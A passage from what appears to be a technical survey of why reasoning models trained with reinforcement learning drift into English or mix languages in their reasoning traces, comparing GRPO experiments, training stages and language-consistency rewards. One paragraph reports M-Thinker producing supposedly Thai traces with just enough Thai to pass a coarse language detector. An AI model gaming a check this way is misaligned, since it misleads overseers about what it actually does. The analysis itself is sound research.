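| Thai | 81.7 → 1.4 (+27.2) | 94.2 → 84.1 (+16.3) | 87.2 → 8.3 (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 75.8 → 0.3 (+37.8) | 82.9 → 0.3 (+17.1) | 98.8 → 99.3 (+4.9) |

In every collapse, English replaced most of the lost words. Llama and Qwen also each gained the most accuracy in the language that collapsed. But a model can improve without a collapse. Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing mostly Thai, almost as much as it gained in Ukrainian by switching to English.

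A collapsed trace is in English throughout. In one example, the question was in Japanese, about roses and dahlias in a vase. The model reasoned in English and changed the dahlias to daisies, but still reached the correct total of 15 flowers. A trace can contain some English without having collapsed. Some traces kept English headings such as "Annual Revenue" above Korean sentences, and others used names like "Dijkstra" in Chinese text.

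The collapse also occurred in a larger model. After GRPO on Chinese and Korean problems, OLMo-2-7B wrote 0.3% of its words in Chinese and 0.2% in Korean, while its accuracy rose by 33.6 and 58.3 points. Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 90% of its words in the prompt's language in both cases and gained about 8 points in accuracy.

To find out where the gains came from, Park and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B each test problem in English and in Chinese, before and after the Chinese training. The share of problems it solved only in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. They conclude that the model was sending Chinese problems through its stronger English reasoning. They also point out that, of the problems the trained model solved in Chinese, it solved 95.7% in English too. This adds little, because the figure was already about 94% before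 training.

### What the backbones suggest about pretraining

OLMo 2, whose developers trained it mainly on English and report only its English performance, drifted into English in all five languages. Llama and Qwen, whose documentation describes multilingual abilities, each drifted in one. This supports the idea that a more balanced pretraining mix helps a model keep reasoning in a language during reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues describe little drift in Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of training text, more in Korean, and the most in Thai and Ukrainian.

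Thai and Ukrainian don't fit the gradient well. Llama lost Ukrainian and kept Thai, while Qwen lost Thai and kept Ukrainian. If the amount of text available in a language decided the outcome, the two models should have lost mostly the same languages, unless their developers trained them on very different amounts of Thai and Ukrainian.

The published figures allow a rough check on whether the accuracy gap or the existing share of English better explains the results. Before training, Qwen solved about 74% of the problems in English and 35% to 39% in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Ukrainian. Although the gap was similar in all four languages, only Thai collapsed. Qwen already used the most English in Thai, at 9.4% of words, compared with 1.5% or less in the other three. Llama collapsed only in Ukrainian, where English made up 16.0% of words before training, compared with less than 9% elsewhere.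 OLMo used similar amounts of English at the start, but its accuracy was 45 to 68 points lower in the other languages than in English, and it collapsed in all of them.

This pattern matches the formula above but comes from only two languages in two models. The starting figure for Llama in Ukrainian is also in doubt, because the paper's main table implies that 82.9% of the words were Ukrainian and its appendix implies 97.9%. If the appendix is right, there was very little English to begin with. The English word count is also only a proxy for the number of English traces, since some of the words are headings and technical terms.

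Qwen switched from Thai to English even though it had also learned from a large amount of Chinese text and could have switched to Chinese. This rules out a simple rule that Chinese-developed models drift toward Chinese. It does not show whether Qwen switched to English because English dominated its pretraining data or because it was more accurate in English, since it solved about 74% of problems in English and 62% in Chinese before reinforcement learning.

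The comparison between backbones has other weaknesses. Park and colleagues did not change any model's pretraining, so OLMo 2 may differ from the others for reasons unrelated to language. The three models in the main runs had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 was the smallest. Classing Llama-3.2 as not English-dominant is also questionable. Little of the pretraining text for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative, was multilingual, and Park and colleagues' introduction cites the Llama 3 report among its examples of English-dominant models.

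### Harder problems

When trained on GSM8K, Qwen kept reasoning in Korean, and doubling the training from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made almost no difference. Park and colleagues then added about 7,000 translated problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, a harder collection. After 2,000 steps on the combined data, the share of Korean words on GSM8K test problems was 14.5%, compared with 94.0% without the harder problems. On MATH-500, the set of competition problems, it fell to 2.1%.

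Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5% on GSM8K and from 27.1% to 46.7% on MATH-500. The harder problems therefore increased the benefit of reasoning in English, as the selection account predicts. But adding them also changed the amount and type of training data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on translated Korean solutions to the same combined problems. This supervised training kept the share of Korean words at 96.8% on GSM8K and 94.5% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 30.9%, below the 46.7% that GRPO reached by switching to English. Since both methods used the same problems, the problems alone did not cause the switch.

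The change of language carried over to questions the model had not trained on. On Korean questions from Global MMLU-Lite, a general-knowledge test, 23.4% of the words in the collapsed model's traces were Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on easy problems. But the collapsed model's accuracy was only 1.9 points higher, at 33.4%, so English helped much less there than in mathematics.

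Park and colleagues also tried to restore Korean reasoning in a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's traces. They trained it further with GRPO on Korean GSM8K, but the share of Korean words fell steeply.

### Keeping the reasoning in Ukrainian

The Ukrainian run with Llama was the test case for several remedies. One was to make the model's sampling less random during training. A lower temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and a lower top-p excludes the least likely ones. Either change should make English openings rarer on Ukrainian prompts, leaving GRPO less English to reinforce.

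Another remedy was a language-consistency reward, similar to the one DeepSeek used for R1. Park and colleagues added the target-language word ratio to the reward for a correct answer:

$$r_{\text{total}}(y) = r_{\text{correct}}(y) + \lambda \cdot \text{TargetWR}(y), \qquad \lambda = 0.5$$

In a second version, a response earned the full 0.5 bonus if at least half its words were Ukrainian and it had more than 10 words. The researchers also tried resampling any response with at least 50% English words, and training on several languages at once.

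The table shows the results of each remedy, in per cent. A dash marks a result that the paper doesn't give.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
| GRPO on Ukrainian | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 |
| Top-p of 0.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 | 36.1 |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 |
| Ukrainian and Korean | 72.1 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
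| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 |
| Proportional language reward | 62.5 | 81.6 | – |
| Threshold language reward | 62.1 | 85.0 | – |
| Discarding English responses | 63.8 | 88.0 | – |

Every remedy except adding Korean alone restored Ukrainian reasoning, but the remedies that worked lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The models that kept reasoning in Ukrainian still scored 8 to 12 points higher than the untrained model, so roughly half or more of the original 17-point gain was possible without English. On MATH-500, the gain nearly vanished whenever the model stayed in Ukrainian. English seems to have been the main source of improvement on hard problems but less necessary on easy ones.

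The sampling changes worked, which supports the view that collapse starts from English responses the model produces by chance. The multilingual results are harder to interpret. The four-language mix restored Ukrainian and the two-language mix did not, but the four-language mix also added Chinese and English, so the number of languages may not be the reason.

By the formula above, a language reward works only if it outweighs the accuracy gap between English and Ukrainian. With the proportional bonus, an all-Ukrainian response earns $u + 0.5$ on average and an all-English one earns $e$, so English gains only if its accuracy is more than 50 points higher. In the example of eight responses, the gap is 67 points, so the bonus reduces the average English advantage from 1 to about 0.3 but does not eliminate it. Llama's gap between English and Ukrainian prompts before training was smaller, about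 26 points, which is consistent with the bonus being large enough in that run.

A model can also earn a language bonus without reasoning consistently in the target language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes M-Thinker, a model whose training combined a language check with a score from a stronger model that judged the reasoning. Its supposedly Thai traces often contained Chinese and English, with just enough Thai to pass a coarse language detector.

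Researchers disagree about whether rewarding language consistency lowers accuracy. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), adding such a reward to a variant of GRPO lowered accuracy, especially in low-resource languages. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment on a small model in which an accuracy-only reward reduced language consistency to zero and a language reward restored it with no loss of accuracy. The effect on accuracy evidently depends on the model and the task.

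Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on how far a model's language may drift from human language also limits the highest reward the model can reach. Their proof doesn't establish how large this loss of reward must be. It also doesn't show that the reasoning itself must change, because a change in the answers alone counts as drift. They leave open whether switching between human languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it too.

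### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning compared

Park and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning in one language and one model. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, on mathematics in English, Chinese, German and other languages. Some copies learned by imitating solutions and others by GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

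Reinforcement learning improved accuracy across languages much more than supervised fine-tuning did. On MGSM, a multilingual set of grade-school math problems, the model trained on German with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, averaged 71.5% over ten languages, compared with 46.3% for supervised fine-tuning on German and 31.8% for the base model. GRPO on English averaged 62.7%, and the researchers were surprised that non-English training data worked better.

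The languages of the responses may explain why. The next table shows, as percentages, each model's average accuracy on MMath500, a harder test in six languages, and how often it responded in the language of the question.

| Training | Accuracy, six languages | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 99.4 | 91.4 | 94.5 |
| Supervised, English | 46.8 | 98.6 | 99.3 | 83.7 |
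| Supervised, Chinese | 39.8 | 99.7 | 98.9 | 81.3 |
| Supervised, German | 30.6 | 94.2 | 85.5 | 99.1 |
| GRPO, English | 55.7 | 99.9 | 89.0 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, Chinese | 61.3 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRPO, German | 61.4 | 99.7 | 4.8 | 0.0 |

After GRPO on German problems, the model no longer answered any German question mainly in German. After GRPO on English problems, it still answered 96.2% of German questions in German. The worked example explains the difference. An English prompt almost always produces only English responses, so GRPO usually has no other language to compare them with, and nothing in training rewards a change in how the model handles German. A German prompt can produce responses in both languages, and GRPO then reinforces the language with the more accurate responses.

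The new language was mostly English, according to a separate count. For 100 questions in each of six languages, Huang and colleagues had a language model list the main languages of each response. They scored a language 1 if it came first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third. English averaged 0.228 in the base model, 0.294 after GRPO on English, 0.819 after GRPO on German and 0.873 after GRPO on Chinese.

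The count isn't fully reliable. It gives the model with supervised English training a German score of almost zero, but by the other measure, that model answers 83.7% of German questions in German. The two measures agree much better on the GRPO models.

Switching to English would also explain much of the advantage of non-English training data. On English questions in MMath500, the models trained with GRPO on English and on German scored 62.7% and 62.8%. On German questions, they scored 50.9% and 60.7%. The German-trained model did about as well in every language as in English, as one would expect if it always reasoned in English. This isn't the whole explanation, since on MGSM the German-trained model also beat the English-trained model on English questions, by 5.2 points.

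Huang and colleagues then tested whether the freedom to switch languages caused the gains. They trained the models again with a reward that weighted a correct answer and answering in the language of the question equally. Nearly all responses were then in the language of the question, but average accuracy on MMath500 fell from 61.4% to 52.0% for German training and from 61.3% to 53.9% for Chinese training. The German-trained model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on German questions and 18.5 on Japanese questions, but only 0.4 on English questions.

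One example is a German question about how much profit a club made from a cake sale. The model trained on German without the language reward reasoned in English, kept the German word "Kekse" for the cookies, and correctly answered 78 dollars. The model with the language reward reasoned in German, valued the cupcakes at half their price, and answered 76.

Instructing the models to use the language of the question gave a less clear result. The Chinese-trained model followed the instruction on Chinese questions, and its average accuracy fell to 53.7%. The German-trained model did not follow it on German questions, and its accuracy fell by less than one point. In these runs, accuracy fell substantially only where the reasoning changed language.

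Huang and colleagues propose that training in German works well partly because the model is more uncertain in German, which leads it to try other languages. When they sampled six responses to each question from the base model, the German responses resembled one another less than those in any other language they tested. This is consistent with the role of chance English responses in Park and colleagues' experiments. Huang and colleagues also suggest that German's grammatical complexity may help, but they did not test this.

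They repeated the accuracy comparison with SmolLM3-3B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Base and found the same ranking, but did not report which languages those models responded in. The average advantage of German over English training on MGSM was 8.8 points in the 3B model and 2.0 in the 7B model, so the benefit of switching may shrink as models become better at languages other than English.

### Larger experiments

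*GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of GRPO outside English. The team, at Apple, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families on puzzles, logic and arithmetic in 11 languages. In every run, a correct answer earned a bonus if the model reasoned in the chosen language, which was English for one set of models and the language of the prompt for another. Because of this reward, the study is not a direct replication of cross-lingual collapse.

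On the languages they had trained on, the models with the English bonus were on average 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German. The average gap is much smaller than the losses of 7 to 9 points that Huang and colleagues found. Dobler and colleagues think sustained training in a language closes part of the gap. Their method also started with the easiest problems and adjusted the difficulty to the model's success rate, whereas the collapse in Korean came when Park and colleagues added harder problems. Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

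The bonus for reasoning in the prompt's language couldn't work if a model never used that language, so Dobler and colleagues applied it only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were in that language. All the Qwen3 base models met this condition. Most of the post-trained Qwen3 models met it only for Chinese, though the 8-billion-parameter model also met it for German and Russian. During post-training, these models had almost stopped reasoning in most of the other languages. That fits cross-lingual collapse, but post-training usually also includes supervised fine-tuning, which can have the same effect.

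## When language mixing appears in the training of released models

In the GRPO experiments, researchers took one finished model and trained it further. A released reasoning model has usually gone through more stages of training, with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback between pretraining and RLVR. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published models from several of these stages, so researchers can give each version the same problems and look for the stage where mixing starts.

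### The QwQ and DeepSeek families

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on MATH-500 in English and Chinese. Its detector strips out formulas, digits and mathematical names such as "sin" or "ABCD", sorts the remaining text into Chinese characters and English words, and counts a switch wherever the text changes from one to the other. Li and colleagues asked the models that don't normally reason at length to write long solutions, so that the traces would be comparable.

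All the columns except the last describe responses to the Chinese problems.

| Model | Latest training | Problems with a switch (%) | Switches per problem | Tokens between switches | Tokens not in Chinese (%) | English problems with a switch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8 | 1.98 | 668 | 1.42 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, human feedback | 8.8 | 0.36 | 1,987 | 0.23 | 0.0 |
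| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4 | 7.22 | 217 | 4.28 | 0.6 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2 | 6.20 | 586 | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Pretraining | 32.2 | 9.95 | 191 | 2.53 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised, human feedback | 8.4 | 0.39 | 3,575 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR directly after pretraining | 10.9 | 0.21 | 7,049 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1 | 4.39 | 688 | 0.38 | 0.0 |
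| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised, on R1 data | 23.6 | 2.46 | 1,129 | 0.31 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Supervised, on R1 data | 21.2 | 1.94 | 1,292 | 0.24 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues explain the pattern by training stage. Web text contains some mixed-language writing, so a base model learns to mix a little. Mixing then falls because the examples for supervised fine-tuning are mostly in one language, since people have to read them, and human feedback rewards similar responses. RLVR checks only the outcome, which removes that pressure. If mixed traces also reach the right answer more often, GRPO makes them more common because it compares responses within groups.

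QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 387 of the 500 Chinese problems but on only three of the English ones. One of its English solutions, about an imaginary currency, switched to Chinese near the end with 一致的结果是6 Trinkets ("the consistent result is 6 Trinkets"). If mathematics is a guide, the Chinese drawing session that surprised Simon Willison was an example of the rarer direction, from English to Chinese. Li and colleagues conclude that English is still the model's preferred language for reasoning.

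This mixing is much milder than cross-lingual collapse. About 96% of the tokens in the Preview's Chinese traces were in Chinese. Most switches were a word or phrase inside a sentence, as in 因为除法会undefined ("because the division becomes undefined"). The English word takes one token and the Chinese equivalents take two, which slightly supports the guess that models switch to save tokens. Other switches were to English names such as "Pythagorean identity" or stock phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". Sometimes the model switched entirely to English when it was stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

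### Weaknesses in the comparison

A single English word marks a whole problem as mixed, so longer traces are more likely to count as mixed. The length matching only partly worked. On Chinese problems, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 672 tokens on average and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 1,580. But length alone can't explain the jump in mixing between them, because QwQ-32B-Preview also switched languages about nine times as often per token.

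Output length may explain most of the result for the later QwQ-32B, which wrote about 3,400 tokens per problem, over three times as many as the base model. Per token, it switched languages only slightly more often than the base model, and a smaller share of its text was in English. In the Qwen family, there is fairly clear evidence that supervised training and human feedback suppress mixing, but only QwQ-32B-Preview mixed much more than the base model. Li and colleagues suspect that Qwen added a language constraint for the later release.

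The DeepSeek family fits the explanation less well. R1-Zero should be the best test, because DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Yet R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems, close to the 8.4% of the chat model DeepSeek-V3 and well below the 27.1% of R1, which DeepSeek had trained to keep to one language. R1-Zero wrote a larger share of non-Chinese text than R1 but switched languages fewer times, so which model mixes more depends on the measure. The base model can't serve as a baseline, because Li and colleagues excluded it from their interpretation after it rambled about irrelevant things and failed to stop.

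They suggest that the R1-Zero result comes from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable token. If an English word has a probability of 0.1% at each of 2,000 steps, a model that samples at random will write at least one English word in about 86% of its traces, while a greedy model will write none. DeepSeek sampled at random when it trained R1-Zero. It also avoided greedy decoding in its evaluations because it found that this made long reasoning more repetitive and results more variable between checkpoints.

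Every row of the table used greedy decoding, however, and the Preview still mixed languages on most Chinese problems, so its English words were often the model's first choice rather than an accident of sampling. Li and colleagues call their claim about RLVR preliminary because models trained with it typically also go through other stages, such as supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

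### Checkpoints from one training run

Li and colleagues studied how language mixing develops during the training of one model, Tina-Open-RS1. Its developers trained it with GRPO from a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of R1, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Li and colleagues gave English MATH-500 problems to checkpoints saved during this training and compared the average scores of mixed and monolingual responses.

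| Training step | Mixed responses (%) | Score, mixed | Score, monolingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6 | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8 | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4 | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9 | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100.0 | 0.688 | – |
| 2,400 | 100.0 | 0.688 | – |

Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced mixed responses because they consistently did better. The first four rows fit this explanation. But at step 1,200 the monolingual responses scored higher. That should have pushed the model back toward one language, yet by step 1,800 every response was mixed.

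The reversal may be noise. The percentages and scores in the table match a sample of 64 responses per checkpoint, which would leave only nine monolingual responses at step 1,200. The same small sample weakens the evidence from the earlier steps. The published group averages also combine to give the average over all responses at a checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't seem to control for the problem. If mixing was more common on some problems than on others, differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap.

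Before the extra training, the small model mixed languages in a quarter of its responses to English problems, while the two larger R1 distillations in the family comparison never switched languages on an English problem. Differences in decoding may explain this gap.

Whether mixed reasoning is more accurate also depends on how a model mixes languages. Lin and Jurgens extended their collection of traces to 120 fine-tuning conditions across three models and seven languages, and analyzed more than 80,000 traces. Correct answers were associated with reasoning mostly in English, accurate switches and a more even mix of languages. Frequent switching was associated with wrong answers. If these associations hold during training, GRPO wouldn't necessarily favour mixing in itself.

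### DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero occasionally combined English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, and neither reward depended on language. The company suspects that the mixing came from pretraining, because the base model's training text was mostly Chinese and English. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' explanation. Pretraining would determine which languages are available, and RLVR would leave the model free to combine them. DeepSeek also noticed that mixing was especially common when the training prompts were in more than one language.

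DeepSeek then tried to remove the mixing at several points in R1's training. To make the first supervised examples, its researchers sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had DeepSeek-V3 translate the reasoning into the language of the question. During reinforcement learning, they added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the trace written in the target language. For a later round of supervised training, with about 800,000 examples, they discarded reasoning in mixed languages.

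The language reward strongly discourages a complete change of language but barely discourages an occasional word in another language. DeepSeek added the share of words in the target language directly to the rest of the reward, with twice the weight that Park and colleagues gave their proportional bonus. A complete change of language therefore couldn't raise the total reward, because accuracy would have to rise by more than 100 percentage points to make up for the loss. But a trace of 2,000 words loses only 0.01 if 20 of them are English. That could be why R1 used some English on 27.1% of Li and colleagues' Chinese problems and yet wrote more than 99% of its tokens in Chinese. Such a small loss can still matter when every response in a group is correct, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the language share may account for most of the difference between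 those rewards.

Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in their study of language mixing, both cite a loss of performance from DeepSeek's language consistency reward as a sign that mixing may help R1 reason. The evidence for a loss is narrow. DeepSeek compared training with and without the reward on a 7-billion-parameter distilled model. With the reward, performance was comparable on a mathematics benchmark and slightly worse on a coding benchmark. The test doesn't show how much accuracy R1 itself, which is nearly a hundred times larger, lost because of the reward.

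The same test gives better evidence about the origin of mixing than the comparison of model families. Without the language reward, the model's language consistency declined steadily during reinforcement learning, and with the reward it stayed stable. Both runs used the same backbone, so differences in pretraining can't explain the result. However, this evidence comes from one small model that had already learned from R1's data.

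The finished R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the AIME competition (79.8% against 77.9%) and on MATH-500. It scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models differ in much more than the language of their traces, so these scores don't isolate the effect of removing the mixing.

DeepSeek lists language mixing among R1's remaining limitations. When a question is in neither Chinese nor English, the model may reason and even answer in English. DeepSeek suggests that R1 gets better results in the two languages that dominated its pretraining. This is the selection explanation, but DeepSeek reports no experiment testing it.

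### Distillation as a second route

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller, existing Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It did not then train them with reinforcement learning.

To measure how they mixed languages, Wang and colleagues split each trace into lines and identified the language of each line with software. They averaged the results over a set of problems and calculated the entropy of the distribution:

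$$H = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell \log p_\ell$$

Here $p_\ell$ is the share of language $\ell$. If all the lines are in one language, the entropy is 0. A mix of 50% English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of about 1.03 with natural logarithms. With only two languages, an entropy of 0.07 means about 1% of the lines are in the second language, and 0.23 means about 6%.

The test problems were logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. The columns give the entropy for each question language.

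| Model | Arabic | English | French | Hindi | Japanese | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Its R1 distillation | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Its R1 distillation | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
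| Its R1 distillation | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The average rose in all three pairs. For Llama, most of the increase came from Arabic and French. On Arabic questions, the distilled model mixed Arabic with English, Persian and Chinese. R1 averaged 0.15, less than any of the three distilled models.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the mixing arose because the training examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which is consistent with DeepSeek's description of the data. A model that has seen long reasoning in only two languages may fall back on them when a question in Arabic requires long reasoning. Barua and colleagues' models, which learned long reasoning only from English examples, had similar trouble reasoning in other languages. The model is unlikely to have learned mixing by imitating mixed traces, because DeepSeek says it filtered them out.

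The entropy measure can miss language switching or suggest mixing where there is none. A model that answers every Arabic question entirely in English scores 0, the same as one that stays in Arabic, so the measure misses complete cross-lingual collapse. Because it pools the traces, a model that writes half of them in one language and half in another scores 0.69, even if no single trace mixes languages. It also works line by line, so it misses most of the single words that Li and colleagues count. On Chinese questions, the two measures moved in opposite directions when the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was distilled. The share of problems with a switch rose from 14.8% to 21.2% in Li and colleagues' data, while the entropy in Wang and colleagues' data fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The two studies also used different tasks, so either change could be real.

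Wang and colleagues also found that entropy generally rises with difficulty. In the Llama distillation, it was 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics, averaged over the languages of the questions. It was higher in science and mathematics than in the humanities, even where the models' accuracy was similar. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages slightly more often per token as its traces grew longer.

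### How other developers suppress mixing

The French company Mistral reports in *Magistral* (2025) that reinforcement learning on mathematics and code often leads to mixed-language responses unless developers prevent it. In early experiments without language constraints, its model frequently combined English, Chinese and Russian words, so the problem isn't limited to models from Chinese companies. Mistral added a language-consistency reward and translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. The resulting model followed the user's language with little mixing, and Mistral says it kept its performance on reasoning tasks. It could also reason in languages outside the six. The translated problems alone probably wouldn't have been enough, since Huang and colleagues' models switched to English after plain GRPO on German or Chinese problems.

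In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA penalized language mixing during a stage that resembles training on human feedback, in which a separate model scores the responses. If the prompt was entirely in English and the response contained any non-English tokens, the response received the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

Human feedback on a chat model covers everything the model writes, but feedback on a reasoning model may not cover the trace, so it may not suppress language mixing there. NVIDIA's scoring model normally received only the question and the final answer, so the language of the reasoning could not affect the score directly. DeepSeek's helpfulness score for R1 also covered only the final text. Such feedback can leave the trace as unconstrained as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does.

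A penalty this large can also distort the comparison among the other responses. Suppose four responses score 2, three score 1 and a mixed one scores −9. Under GRPO's formula, the advantages are about +0.5, +0.2 and −2.6, respectively. The three weaker responses would be below average without the mixed one, but its low score puts them above average, so training makes them more probable. The rule also does not cover the more common kind of mixing, in which a model uses English for a question in another language.

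Developers who want models to reason in other languages need to reward them for it. *ReasonXL* (2026) describes such a reward for German, Italian, Spanish and French. Language-identification software scores the trace and the final text separately, and the trace gets 60% of the weight in the combined language score. That score has a weight of 0.2 in the total reward.

Such rewards can miss language mixing if the detector picks one main language for a whole response, as happened with M-Thinker's supposedly Thai traces. *AdaMame* (2026) measured the effect in a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation on multilingual mathematics problems. The share of traces containing more than one language was 56.7% before further training, 70.2% after one round of M-Thinker's training, and 82.0% after two. Because a trace with a lot of switching could still earn a perfect consistency score, *AdaMame* uses a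 stricter measure that combines the share of lines and the share of words in the right language.

Closed laboratories mostly hide raw traces from users and don't release models from earlier training stages, so outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on their systems. Wang and colleagues did collect traces from one commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its entropy on college mathematics was 0.84, about twice that of any of the nine open models in the same comparison.

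## Whether the written reasoning mirrors the internal language

The logit lens shows English in the middle layers of many multilingual models, and reasoning models often write in English without being asked to. Two accounts of how reinforcement learning changes the language of a reasoning trace differ on whether the written English reflects the internal language.

According to the surfacing account, the middle layers favour English, and the later layers convert the result into the user's language. Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback maintain that conversion because they favour text in the user's language. RLVR checks only the final answer, which removes the pressure to convert, so the model writes its reasoning in English. According to the selection account, English responses become more common during training because they are more often correct, whatever language the middle layers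 favour.

### What each account predicts

Because each layer adds to the hidden state, the difference between two tokens' scores splits at any layer $j$ into what is already there and what the later layers add. Let $u_E$ be the unembedding row for an English word and $u_P$ the row for its equivalent in the prompt's language. Leaving aside the rescaling after the last layer,

$$(u_E - u_P)\cdot h^{(m)} = a - c, \qquad a = (u_E - u_P)\cdot h^{(j)}$$

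Here $a$ is the lean toward English that the logit lens measures at layer $j$, and $c$ is the later layers' correction toward the prompt's language.

Suppose $a$ is 3 and $c$ is 8 on a Ukrainian prompt. The difference is −5, so the English word is less than 1% as probable as the Ukrainian one. If training lowers $c$ to 2, the difference becomes 1 and the English word is almost three times as probable as the Ukrainian one. This is surfacing, because $a$, the lean in the middle layers, hasn't changed. But training could produce the same output by raising $a$ to 9 and leaving $c$ at 8. The selection account allows either change, since it concerns only which responses earn more reward.

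| Observation | Surfacing | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers before reinforcement learning | favour English | may favour any language |
| Middle layers afterwards | much the same | may change or stay the same |
| Accuracy is equal in both languages | English can still spread | no systematic drift |
| The most accurate language differs from the latent language | traces move to the latent language | traces move to the most accurate language |
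| Position of switches | on words that pass through English, inside sentences in the prompt's language | mostly at the start of a trace |

A change confined to the last layers would therefore fit both accounts, while a large change in the middle layers would count against surfacing.

The surfacing account is incomplete because not rewarding Ukrainian isn't the same as rewarding English. Under GRPO, the average push toward English is zero when the two languages are equally accurate, so something else has to weaken the conversion into Ukrainian. Training changes weights throughout the model, and some of these changes may accidentally damage the conversion, which the reward does nothing to repair. English would then spread because the model produces it when the conversion fails.

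Two of the GRPO experiments are evidence against wear as the main cause. Huang and colleagues' model kept answering German questions in German after training on English problems, although that training did not reward German. The test is imperfect because English prompts may hardly affect the weights that produce German. In Park and colleagues' runs, harder problems made Qwen's Korean collapse but longer training did not, whereas wear should depend more on the amount of training than on the problems' difficulty.

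The other possibility is that the conversion causes mistakes. *Lost in Multilinguality* traced most of the errors it examined to the last layers, where a model adapts its answer to the output language. A trace in English would avoid such errors at every step, so it would reach the right answer more often and GRPO would favour it. The accounts would then be compatible, because the internal preference would make English more accurate and selection would make it more common.

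The strength of selection toward English depends on how much more accurate English is, and Dobler and colleagues found only a small gap on average. If the gap within a single model were 3 points instead of the 26 that separated English and Ukrainian prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, selection would be about a ninth as strong for the same mix of responses. Despite the small average gap, some combinations of model and language lost a lot of accuracy on languages or tasks outside their training, even as they improved elsewhere.

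### Where in a sentence the language changes

If a model occasionally failed to convert its internal English into the prompt's language, English nouns or verbs would appear in otherwise normal sentences, since those are the words that Schut and colleagues most often found passing through English. Most of the switches that Li and colleagues found in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces were also words or phrases inside a sentence. But the model could instead be imitating people, who also use English terms when they write about mathematics in other languages.

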